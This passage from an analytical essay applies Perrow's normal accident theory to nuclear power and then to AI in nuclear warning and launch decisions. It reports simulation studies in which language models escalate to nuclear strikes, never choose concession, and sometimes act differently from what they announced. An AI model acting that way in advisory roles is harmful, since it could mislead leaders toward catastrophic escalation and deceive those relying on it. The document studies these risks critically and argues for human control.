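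Some governments have reconsidered giving up nuclear power. Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and South Korea had all announced plans to phase it out, but Deschenes reports that by 2022 South Korea had put its plan on hold over concerns about energy security, and that the United States was funding reactors at risk of closure. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made dependence on imported fuel look more dangerous. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report from a pro-nuclear campaign, values the extra carbon dioxide from the German exit at about €74 billion at September 2025 prices, but it doesn't subtract anything for accidents the closures may have prevented.

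Even Three Mile Island may generate electricity again. Its undamaged reactor ran until 2019, when the owner closed it because it was losing money. In September 2024 the owner announced a plan to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft, which needs more electricity for its data centres.

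## Whether the theory behind the rule can be tested

American reactors ran for years without killing anyone, and Perrow answered that the big accidents had not yet had time to happen. The Chernobyl explosion then seemed to prove him right. Critics complain that the theory can't be tested, because every accident counts as evidence for it but a clean record doesn't count against it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, ask whether a plane crash shows that Perrow is right, or whether the long decline in plane crashes shows that his opponents are. They conclude that nobody could settle the dispute in the terms the two sides were using.

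The complaint is fair to only part of Perrow's case, which combines three claims that need different evidence.

One claim of the theory is that complex, tightly coupled systems have more system accidents than other systems. Researchers could test this by scoring systems for complexity and coupling without looking at their accident records, then comparing the scores with the records. If the scores did not predict system accidents, the claim would be false.

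Perrow also claimed that a serious accident in such a system is inevitable. No finite record can refute this. If a plant, a dam or a bakery has a fixed yearly chance of disaster, however small, the probability that it never has one is zero. The claim is informative only if it specifies a period. Suppose 400 reactors run for 20 years. If each has a yearly chance of disaster of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster is 55 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it is less than 1 per cent. Perrow's "inevitable" covers both cases, though a government would treat them very differently.

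Perrow also claims that society should abandon some of these systems. This is partly a value judgement, but it also depends on facts about how large an accident could be, what would replace the technology and whether a cheaper remedy exists. Evidence can therefore count against abandoning a system, even if no evidence could count against his claim that accidents are inevitable.

### Comparing complex systems with simple ones

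Perrow acknowledged that his first chart did not test his theory. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few, he might have assumed that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for evidence of that. He called this a "possible circularity" and said a proper test would need new systems and more rigorous concepts.

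Leveson and her colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records and found a poor match. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most accident-prone quarter, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining is lower on the chart but has always been dangerous.

This comparison is weaker evidence against Perrow than it seems, because he expected complex systems to have more system accidents, not more accidents of every kind, and he thought that most mine accidents were preventable component failures. Leveson and her colleagues also cite the high accident rates of refineries and chemical plants as evidence against him, treating them as examples of manufacturing, which he rated as simple and loosely coupled. But Perrow had placed chemical plants separately, in the same quarter as reactors, so their high accident rates support his theory. Testing his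 prediction, however, requires someone to sort accidents into system accidents and component failures, and the test becomes circular again if the sorters know which industry each accident came from.

Their objection to classifying whole industries is stronger. Engineers decide how complex and tightly coupled to make a design, within the limits of physics and cost. One basic design prevailed in the American nuclear industry, which Perrow knew best, but other countries built reactors differently. He classed space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. The hazards differ too. A bakery transforms materials, which Perrow listed as a sign of danger, but it contains nothing that could poison a town. A fair test would compare plants with the same hazard but different designs.

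Oil refineries are well suited to testing the theory. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker scored American refineries for complexity, compared the scores with records of accidental releases, and reported that the more complex refineries had more releases. This supports Perrow's claim about frequency, though complex refineries also have more pipes, valves and joints that can leak, which could explain some of the difference. Most releases are also small, so we can learn little about catastrophes from this result.

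Any further test would need clearer definitions. Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow had conceded that system accidents were few, but the vague concepts are a more serious problem. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time, control and data, and protect against each differently, whereas Perrow used a single scale.

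The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, shows another gap in Perrow's definitions. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, as engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. Every part had worked as specified. Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of failures, so this accident does not strictly qualify, although it is the sort of unforeseen interaction that concerned him. Software accidents often take this form, and anyone who applies his theory to AI should count them as system accidents.

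### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with few accidents, and asked how they managed it. They studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the running of electricity grids. They accepted that a normal accident was always possible in such places, but they found leaders who put safety first, constant training, close attention to small problems, and people who checked one another's work. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

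These studies challenge Perrow's argument that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at once and can't have both. Rochlin found that carrier crews followed rank and strict rules during routine operations, but informal networks took over when an uncertain situation was developing fast. An organisation that can switch like this doesn't need both kinds of control at the same time.

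Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations could copy the aircraft carriers. A sailor who calls off a landing almost always makes things safer, without needing to know anything about the rest of the ship. A pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, which has caused near misses. The operators at Three Mile Island were in an even worse position, because they thought adding water was dangerous when the actual danger was cutting it back.

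The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations because of their good records, so they couldn't tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. The organisations they chose had unusual advantages. Their staff knew nearly everything about the technology, which had changed slowly over decades. In peacetime a carrier's purpose is training, so it loses little by cancelling flights in bad weather. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving ample space between aircraft. Most companies have a purpose other than safety and have to keep changing their products. A company that replaces its AI model every few months has little of the stable, well-understood technology that the researchers described.

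The high-reliability view is also hard to refute. If an organisation regarded as highly reliable has a disaster, supporters of the view can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia argued in 2009 that neither theory was falsifiable as it stood, and that the two seemed to conflict because they dealt with accidents at different points in time. Perrow disagreed. According to their rejoinder, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he maintained that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating, and that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not people follow high-reliability practices.

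That is hard to reconcile with *Accidents, Normal*, where Perrow wrote that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become more linear or more loosely coupled. Perhaps he meant that redesign changes a system but time alone does not. If so, his theory applies to a particular design rather than to a technology for all time, and a recommendation to abandon the technology should be withdrawn once the design changes enough.

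### Sagan's study of the nuclear arsenal

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by asking which better explained accidents and near misses in the history of the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had spent heavily on safety and discipline and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

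One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, which was the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

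Sagan concluded that the high-reliability view failed to explain such events. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found that training was often ineffective, that the organisations frequently did not learn from accidents or drew harmful lessons from them, and that group interests, production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety. He later argued that backup devices may do more harm than good.

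Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. Counting near misses can't settle which, but looking at how each one ended helps. If a barrier designed for the purpose stopped the sequence, that is evidence for the defences. At Volk Field a man in a car stopped it, which looks more like luck and quick thinking. Sagan's evidence about learning is better still, because high-reliability researchers expect organisations to learn from their mistakes, and the ones he studied often did not. None of this shows that a detonation was likely in any given year.

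Sagan's explanation also relies on factors less prominent in Perrow's original theory, such as the limits of what people can work out under uncertainty and the interests of groups inside an organisation. Perrow welcomed these additions, but Hopkins thought that adding group interests and power replaced the theory instead of expanding it. He has a point, since rivalry and concealment could cause accidents in a simple system too.

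### Catastrophes that were not system accidents

One of the facts most awkward for Perrow's theory is that, by his own account, he had no example of a catastrophe caused by a system accident. He had judged that avoidable mistakes caused Bhopal, and in *Accidents, Normal* he extended that judgement to Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, deciding that none of them was truly a system accident. The system accidents he did identify, in chemical plants, aircraft and ships, had killed people without becoming catastrophes. Three Mile Island was a close call. Fukushima is not a clear example either, since a single event, the tsunami, disabled most of the emergency generators at once.

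The unlucky combination of conditions that Perrow saw at Bhopal is rare elsewhere too. The 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, wrecked part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were out shopping. The Vaiont dam in Italy failed without warning and about 3,000 people died, whereas the Grand Teton dam in the United States failed after a few hours' warning and only a few died.

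Perrow's verdict on nuclear power can still hold despite these concessions, because net catastrophic potential covers component failures as well as system accidents. Chernobyl counts in full on the second chart, whoever was to blame. A government deciding whether to keep its reactors needs to know how often they could fail and how badly. The harm to victims is the same whether or not the failure was normal in Perrow's sense.

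But the concessions weaken Perrow's argument that better management is not enough. He held that people could prevent component failure accidents. If catastrophes come mainly from such accidents, complexity is no longer the reason to expect more catastrophes, and he needed another reason to think that people would not make the effort to prevent them.

He offered three: owners press for production, investigators blame operators and leave the system as it was, and companies pass the risk on to the public. He described a large reinsurance company that was making money by moving its premiums between currencies. It hired more traders, cut its staff of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up risky properties. The company's gains more than covered its extra losses, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

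These are plausible causes, and researchers could test them by comparing companies under different pressures. But they apply to a mine as much as to a reactor, so they are not specific to complex systems. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Le Coze (2015) notes that critics have found the technological determinism of Perrow's book too narrow to explain something so social. Le Coze defends a second message in the book as perhaps its most valuable contribution.

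### What a clean record can show

A clean record limits how dangerous a system can plausibly be. If the chance of an accident is *p* in each year, the probability of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* system-years without an accident (a system-year is one system running for one year), we can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*. This figure is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and it assumes that the systems are alike, that they fail independently and that nothing important changes.

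According to Piccard's review, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one that melted. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would show only that a large reactor's yearly chance of an accident was below 3/35, or about one in 12. Perrow was right that such a record should not have reassured anyone, but it was also far too short to show that large reactors were dangerous. Including the accident gives a rate of one per 35 reactor-years, but that exaggerates the danger, because the accident prompted the count and the count ends with it.

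The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving aside partial melts in early reactors such as Fermi, there have been three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (counted as one accident, though three reactors melted). The 3/*n* limit applies only when there have been no accidents, so the observed rate is the better guide here. That rate is about one accident in 6,700 reactor-years. With a little over 400 reactors running, it implies a core-melt accident somewhere in the world about every 16 years, although with so few accidents the true interval could be anywhere from about 5 to 80 years.

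| Record | Accidents | System-years | Yearly chance per system (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactors before Three Mile Island | 0 | about 35 | below 1 in 12 |
| American reactors, 1985 to 2025 | 0 core melts | about 4,000 | below 1 in 1,300 |
| Power reactors worldwide, to about 2025 | 3 core-melt accidents | about 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 (1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300) |
| One AI system in use for two years | 0 | 2 | below 78 per cent |

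Two years of use is too short a record for the 3/*n* approximation, which gives an impossible probability of 1.5. The exact formula gives 78 per cent. An AI system could therefore go two years without a disaster and still be more likely than not to cause one in the next year. Nobody would think that likely of most AI systems, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from knowledge of the system, not from its record.

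Running more copies of a system does not lower the limit on how often society as a whole could suffer an accident; only more years of use would. A company that had run 1,000 copies for those two years might count 2,000 system-years, which brings the limit down to 0.15 per cent a year per copy. But 1,000 copies, each with that yearly chance of an accident, would together still cause an average of 1.5 accidents a year. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so they may all fail in the same situation, and each new version at least partly restarts the count.

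The same arithmetic applies to the 17 American chemical releases that could have been as deadly as Bhopal but were not. That record is compatible with a chance of up to about one in six that the next such release will be a catastrophe.

Regulators face the same problem whenever they set a strict target. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal for reactors. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, calculate what it meant for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile. An accident that killed one person should have a yearly chance of no more than one in 10,000, and an accident that killed a hundred should have a yearly chance of no more than one in a million. They point out that an industry of 100 reactors would need hundreds of years to show that it had met the goal. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need 300 years without such an accident to show that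 it had met the first limit, and 30,000 years for the second.

Engineers therefore calculate the risk instead. In fault tree analysis, they list every sequence of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each failure from experience with pumps, valves and power supplies. They then calculate the probability of each sequence and add these together. The total is too low if they overlook a sequence, or if they treat two safety systems as independent when one fault could disable both. Perrow's theory identifies the systems in which engineers are most likely to make these mistakes. This suggests testing the theory by checking whether calculated risks fall short of observed ones by more in complex, tightly coupled systems than in simple ones.

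### Dated forecasts

In April 1985 the New York Times reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission saw at least a 50 per cent chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island before 2005. No American reactor had one, though a reactor at Chernobyl, outside the United States, exploded a year after the forecast. With about 100 American reactors running for 20 years, the forecast implied a yearly chance of at least one in 2,900 per reactor. Twenty years without such an accident can't refute a 50 per cent forecast, and even the 40 years without one to 2025 would have had a 25 per cent chance at that rate. The American record suggests that the regulator was too pessimistic but doesn't prove it.

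Princeton University Press says Perrow considered the year-2000 computer problem the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time, but it passed without a disaster. He was right, however, that worse reactor accidents would follow Three Mile Island. In *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, he says that the Rasmussen study, an official American risk assessment of the 1970s, found core melts virtually impossible. The study actually put the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The observed rate is three times higher, but the record is still consistent with the estimate. The official analysts therefore did better than Perrow suggested, and the reactor record does not show that they missed the kind of hidden interaction his theory depends on.

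Perrow changed his mind in response to evidence, at least for a time. Some years before Fukushima, he told IEEE Spectrum, in *A Career That's No Accident*, that nuclear plants "could be made safer than I had thought" and that he had become more afraid of global warming. He had revised his view of both the danger and the cost of alternatives, so his verdict on nuclear power was open to evidence, unlike his claim that accidents are inevitable.

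### Cautious trial

Morone and Woodhouse agreed with Perrow that people cannot avoid errors in complex technologies, though they regarded air traffic control as a rare exception. But they asked how a society could survive its errors and learn from them, instead of assuming that it must give the technology up. They studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the ozone layer and the climate, and why none of these had yet caused a catastrophe there. They thought that luck was part of the reason, and that some of the harm might still be to come. But they also found that regulators had been more sensible than expected.

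They put together a procedure from these cases. Regulators should begin by assuming the worst and protecting against it, then reduce the uncertainty through tests and close monitoring, starting with the most important questions. As they learn more, they should tighten or relax the original precautions.

Research on recombinant DNA, which splices genes from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment. For the others it required sealed laboratories and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them. Scientists then tested the worst cases they could think of, particularly with the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. The results were reassuring, and the agency eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Perrow had also wanted to restrict this research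 rather than abandon it, but Morone and Woodhouse add a way to end a restriction through testing.

Reactors fitted the procedure less well. Early regulators relied on a containment building strong enough to withstand the worst accident they thought credible. By the mid-1960s reactors had become so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold, so regulators turned to preventing meltdowns. They could always consider one more precaution, and they had no agreed point at which to stop. Engineers could run a test by melting a large reactor on purpose in some remote place, but a meltdown can take so many courses that even several such tests would probably be inconclusive.

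The procedure has been tested less thoroughly than its reported record of success suggests. The evidence covers only civilian technologies in one country, and the account was written soon after Bhopal and Chernobyl had killed people elsewhere. But the procedure gives a clearer condition for abandonment than the claim that accidents are inevitable. Trial and error works when a society can bear the errors and learns of them reasonably soon. Where these conditions are missing, regulators can sometimes create them, for instance by containing the possible damage or by trying several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did to enrich uranium because it could not wait to see which method worked.

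Some hazards can't be managed by trial and error. Buried nuclear waste may leak after thousands of years, long after the people who made the mistake have died. There is only one atmosphere, so nobody can run a contained trial on it. For such hazards, Morone and Woodhouse list prohibition as the safest and most expensive protection, followed by partial bans and limits on quantity. The United States chose a partial ban for fluorocarbons, prohibiting them in aerosol sprays, where people would hardly miss them, but continuing to use them in refrigerators.

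Decisions in a crisis are among the hardest cases, because time and information are short and even one error may do unacceptable harm. Morone and Woodhouse could recommend only rehearsal. Pilots and reactor operators practise emergencies in simulators, and armed forces practise for nuclear attack in war games. Rehearsal is cheap and probably useful, but people can rehearse only emergencies that someone has thought of, and a system accident begins with a combination of failures that nobody foresaw.

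## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

Perrow put nuclear weapons among the technologies to abandon and military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Nine states still have nuclear weapons. The question here is whether those states could keep the weapons but give up AI in the systems that warn of an attack and order a response, and what they would lose by doing so.

AI could play four roles in nuclear warning and launch decisions. It could detect attacks by interpreting signals from satellites and radars. It could help officers plan in peacetime, for example by proposing targets or running war games. It could advise leaders during a crisis. Or it could have the authority to launch weapons itself. In each case, the system to judge includes the AI and the sensors, communications, people and missiles around it.

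The worst case is the same for all four roles. In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, nearly all of them third- and fourth-party victims. The roles differ in how much stands between an AI's mistake and a launch, and in how much a state would lose by doing without the AI.

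### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where officers monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. It was a tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A siren sounded, and Petrov's screen indicated that a missile had taken off from a base in the United States. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

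Operators saw no missile in the satellite's images, but the base lay near the line between day and night, where one would have been hard to see. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system then reported four more launches. Ground radars could not confirm or refute the reports for several more minutes, until any missiles rose above the horizon. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that engineers had rushed the satellite system into service, and he did not trust it. He again reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived.

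Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as rocket flames. As with the Mars Polar Lander, no part had broken. The designers had chosen the satellites' orbits partly to avoid such reflections, but that night the sun, the clouds and one satellite happened to line up.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported the warning as real, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and they might well have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore uncertain. But he did loosen the coupling of the system, because the warning had to pass through a person who could hold it back for a few minutes and consider facts the computer did not have, such as what a real attack would probably look like. American officers did something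 similar in November 1979. When their computers displayed a training exercise as a real attack, they checked directly with the satellite and radar stations.

Modern AI might have recognised the reflections, especially if engineers had trained it on earlier ones. False alarms have been common. In an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, the economist Lloyd Dumas reports that American warning systems produced more than 1,150 serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or about 144 a year. AI that helped officers dismiss false alarms sooner would make everyone safer.

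Letting the AI judge alarms alone would be far more dangerous. If it mistook one false alarm in a thousand for an attack, the chance of at least one such mistake over 1,150 alarms would be 68 per cent. At one in 100,000, the chance would be only about 1 per cent, but by the 3/*n* rule, confirming that error rate from experience would take 300,000 alarms without a mistake, or about 2,000 years at the old American rate of alarms.

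People are unreliable too. Dumas notes that between 1975 and 1990 the American armed forces permanently removed more than 66,000 people from nuclear duty because of drug abuse, mental illness and other problems. He argues that computers are not the solution, because fallible people design, build and program them. But a machine built by fallible people can still make fewer mistakes than they do. A better reason to keep both people and computers is that they tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This works only if the officer can see the raw data and has time to look at it, because an officer who sees only the AI's conclusion cannot check it independently.

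### Parnas on software that nobody can test

Engineers could test a warning system on simulated attacks as well as on old alarms. In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas explained why such tests would not be enough for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its software would have had to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons against them. Parnas did not object to military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He joined the project's official computing panel, but resigned that June and published his reasons.

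*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In most mechanical systems, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who has tested a beam under several loads can trust it under the loads in between. But software has an enormous number of possible states, and one changed condition can make it do something completely different. Programmers therefore rely on using software in real conditions and then fixing it. For example, the US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers.

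Nobody could test the missile shield against a full nuclear attack before a real one, and a real war would end before anyone could correct a fault. The enemy would choose the decoys and could jam or destroy parts of the network, so the programmers would not know in advance what the software had to recognise or which computers would still be working. Parnas had seen software cope with failed parts only where the failures were predictable, rare and independent, and where the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident the software was correct, even if it was.

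Later experience with smaller missile defences supports Parnas's view. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia looked for an Iraqi missile in the wrong part of the sky because of a timing error in its software. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Programmers had already written a correction, which arrived the next day. Defences against short-range missiles have improved since then, partly because armies have used them in many real attacks. No one can improve a defence against an all-out nuclear attack in this way.

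Other members of the panel answered that a network of loosely coordinated stations, each able to work alone, would be much easier to build and test. Perrow would have approved of the looser coupling, but testing each station separately does not show how all of them would behave in a war.

Parnas was discussing software that people write line by line. Machine learning adds another difficulty because it depends on examples, and there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train the AI on test launches and simulations, which reflect what they expect an attack to look like. A defensive system that fires at a false target mostly wastes interceptors, but a system that retaliates against one starts a nuclear war, so Parnas's argument is stronger against automated retaliation than against the missile shield. His argument matters less for AI that only helps to detect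 attacks, as long as people and other sensors can check its results.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are more likely to use language models for planning and advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations that tested how the models behave in such roles. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

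Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers modelled loosely on those of the Cold War. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

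GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne built the time limits into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Three choices ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini made one of them deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, and a random accident in the simulation turned it into an all-out attack. A model that stops just short of disaster is safe only if nothing else goes wrong at the same time, and Perrow warned against assuming that.

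These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. Under Payne's rules, whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from only 21 games.

Models behaved very differently when researchers simply asked them for advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country that the model advised and some of the wording. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening nuclear force much more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

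The answers also varied when a question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and a non-nuclear option on others.

Even the language a model reasons in, which has no bearing on whether to launch, can reverse its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent deliberately made the game amoral,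 so the launch rates are not forecasts.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and says much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts doesn't learn about those doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

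None of the experiments shows that models give worse advice than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and human advisers can be reckless too. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb and invade Cuba. The better objection to AI advice is that a model tolerable for planning can be dangerous in a crisis, when there is little time to check its answers. In peacetime, planners can ask a model the same question fifty times, compare the answers and throw out the bad ones. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning cannot do this, and may accept a confident recommendation without questioning it.

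### The case for automated retaliation

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider giving a machine authority to retaliate. The system would detect an attack and direct American forces according to decisions the president had made in advance. Deterrence works only if an enemy expects retaliation. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, but one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes, and stealthy or very fast missiles could leave even less time. An enemy might therefore hope to kill the president before he or she could give an order. With the system in place, an enemy would gain nothing by striking first at the leadership.

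Payne mentions survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control.

Automation might even make a false alarm less dangerous. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. In Perrow's terms, Perimeter loosened the coupling between warning and launch, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

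But this argument does not support what Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Perimeter waited for explosions, which are much harder to mistake than missiles in flight, and it left the last step to people. Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. A system that must act before the missiles land has to rely on the kind of warning Petrov received. It also has to be reliably unstoppable for the threat to be convincing, so people could not easily stop it when the warning is false.

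Automation might lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack but raise the yearly chance of an accidental launch. If the two wars would be equally bad, automation is worth having only if it lowers the first chance by more than it raises the second. Nobody can measure either change. But other safeguards can provide much of the same protection against attack while adding less risk of an accident. Missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and the United States has aircraft from which commanders can send orders if bases on the ground are destroyed. A British prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government has been wiped out. Officers given this authority might misuse it or misunderstand the situation, but they could take hours or days to find out whether a war had really begun, while an automated system would have only minutes.

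### Commitments to human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement the United States and China had made together. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of this commitment by August 2026. The exceptions were North Korea and Israel.

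More calls for human control of nuclear weapons followed in late 2026. On 19 October, India told a UN General Assembly committee that humans should make the decision to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Head Topics' *Pakistan Warns UN on AI in Nuclear Decision-Making* reports that Pakistan called for the same at the Security Council and added that nobody should use AI to target another country's nuclear command systems. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

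These commitments have little legal force. The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another in late 2025 on the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control, but its resolutions do not bind states, and several nuclear-armed states voted against the second. In the United States, the annual defence act signed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. This falls short of a ban. A stronger 2023 bill by Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

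The commitments also cover only the last of the four roles. If an AI reports an attack, another AI recommends retaliation, and a president approves it four minutes later, a government could claim that a human made the decision. Governments also have no agreed way to verify the commitments. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software connects a warning centre to a launch officer.

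### Which roles to give up

Perrow's rule gives a different answer for each role. The table leaves out the number of deaths because the worst case is the same for all four roles.

| Role of the AI | Complexity | Coupling | Cost of doing without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks | High: new combinations of weather, sensors and software | Looser if people can check the raw data, tight if they can't | Some false alarms that AI could have caught | Restrict |
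| Planning in peacetime | High, but planners can repeat and compare the results | Loose | More staff work and fewer war games | Tolerate and improve |
| Recommending nuclear threats or strikes in a crisis | High: irrelevant details can change the answer | Tight, because leaders have minutes | Low: leaders have human advisers | Abandon |
| Authority to launch | High, and impossible to test realistically | Tightest: nobody can intervene | Low while submarines and surviving commanders can retaliate | Abandon |

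The conclusion that states should not give AI launch authority is the most secure. The possible harm is as large as any that Perrow considered, and a state that gives up automated launch keeps its weapons and most of its deterrent. Giving it up would be sensible even if a rival refused, because a second automated system would add another source of accidental war. A small nuclear power without submarines has a harder choice, since a surprise attack could destroy its few missiles and its leaders together. Instead of automating launch, it could hide its missiles on mobile launchers or give its commanders orders in advance.

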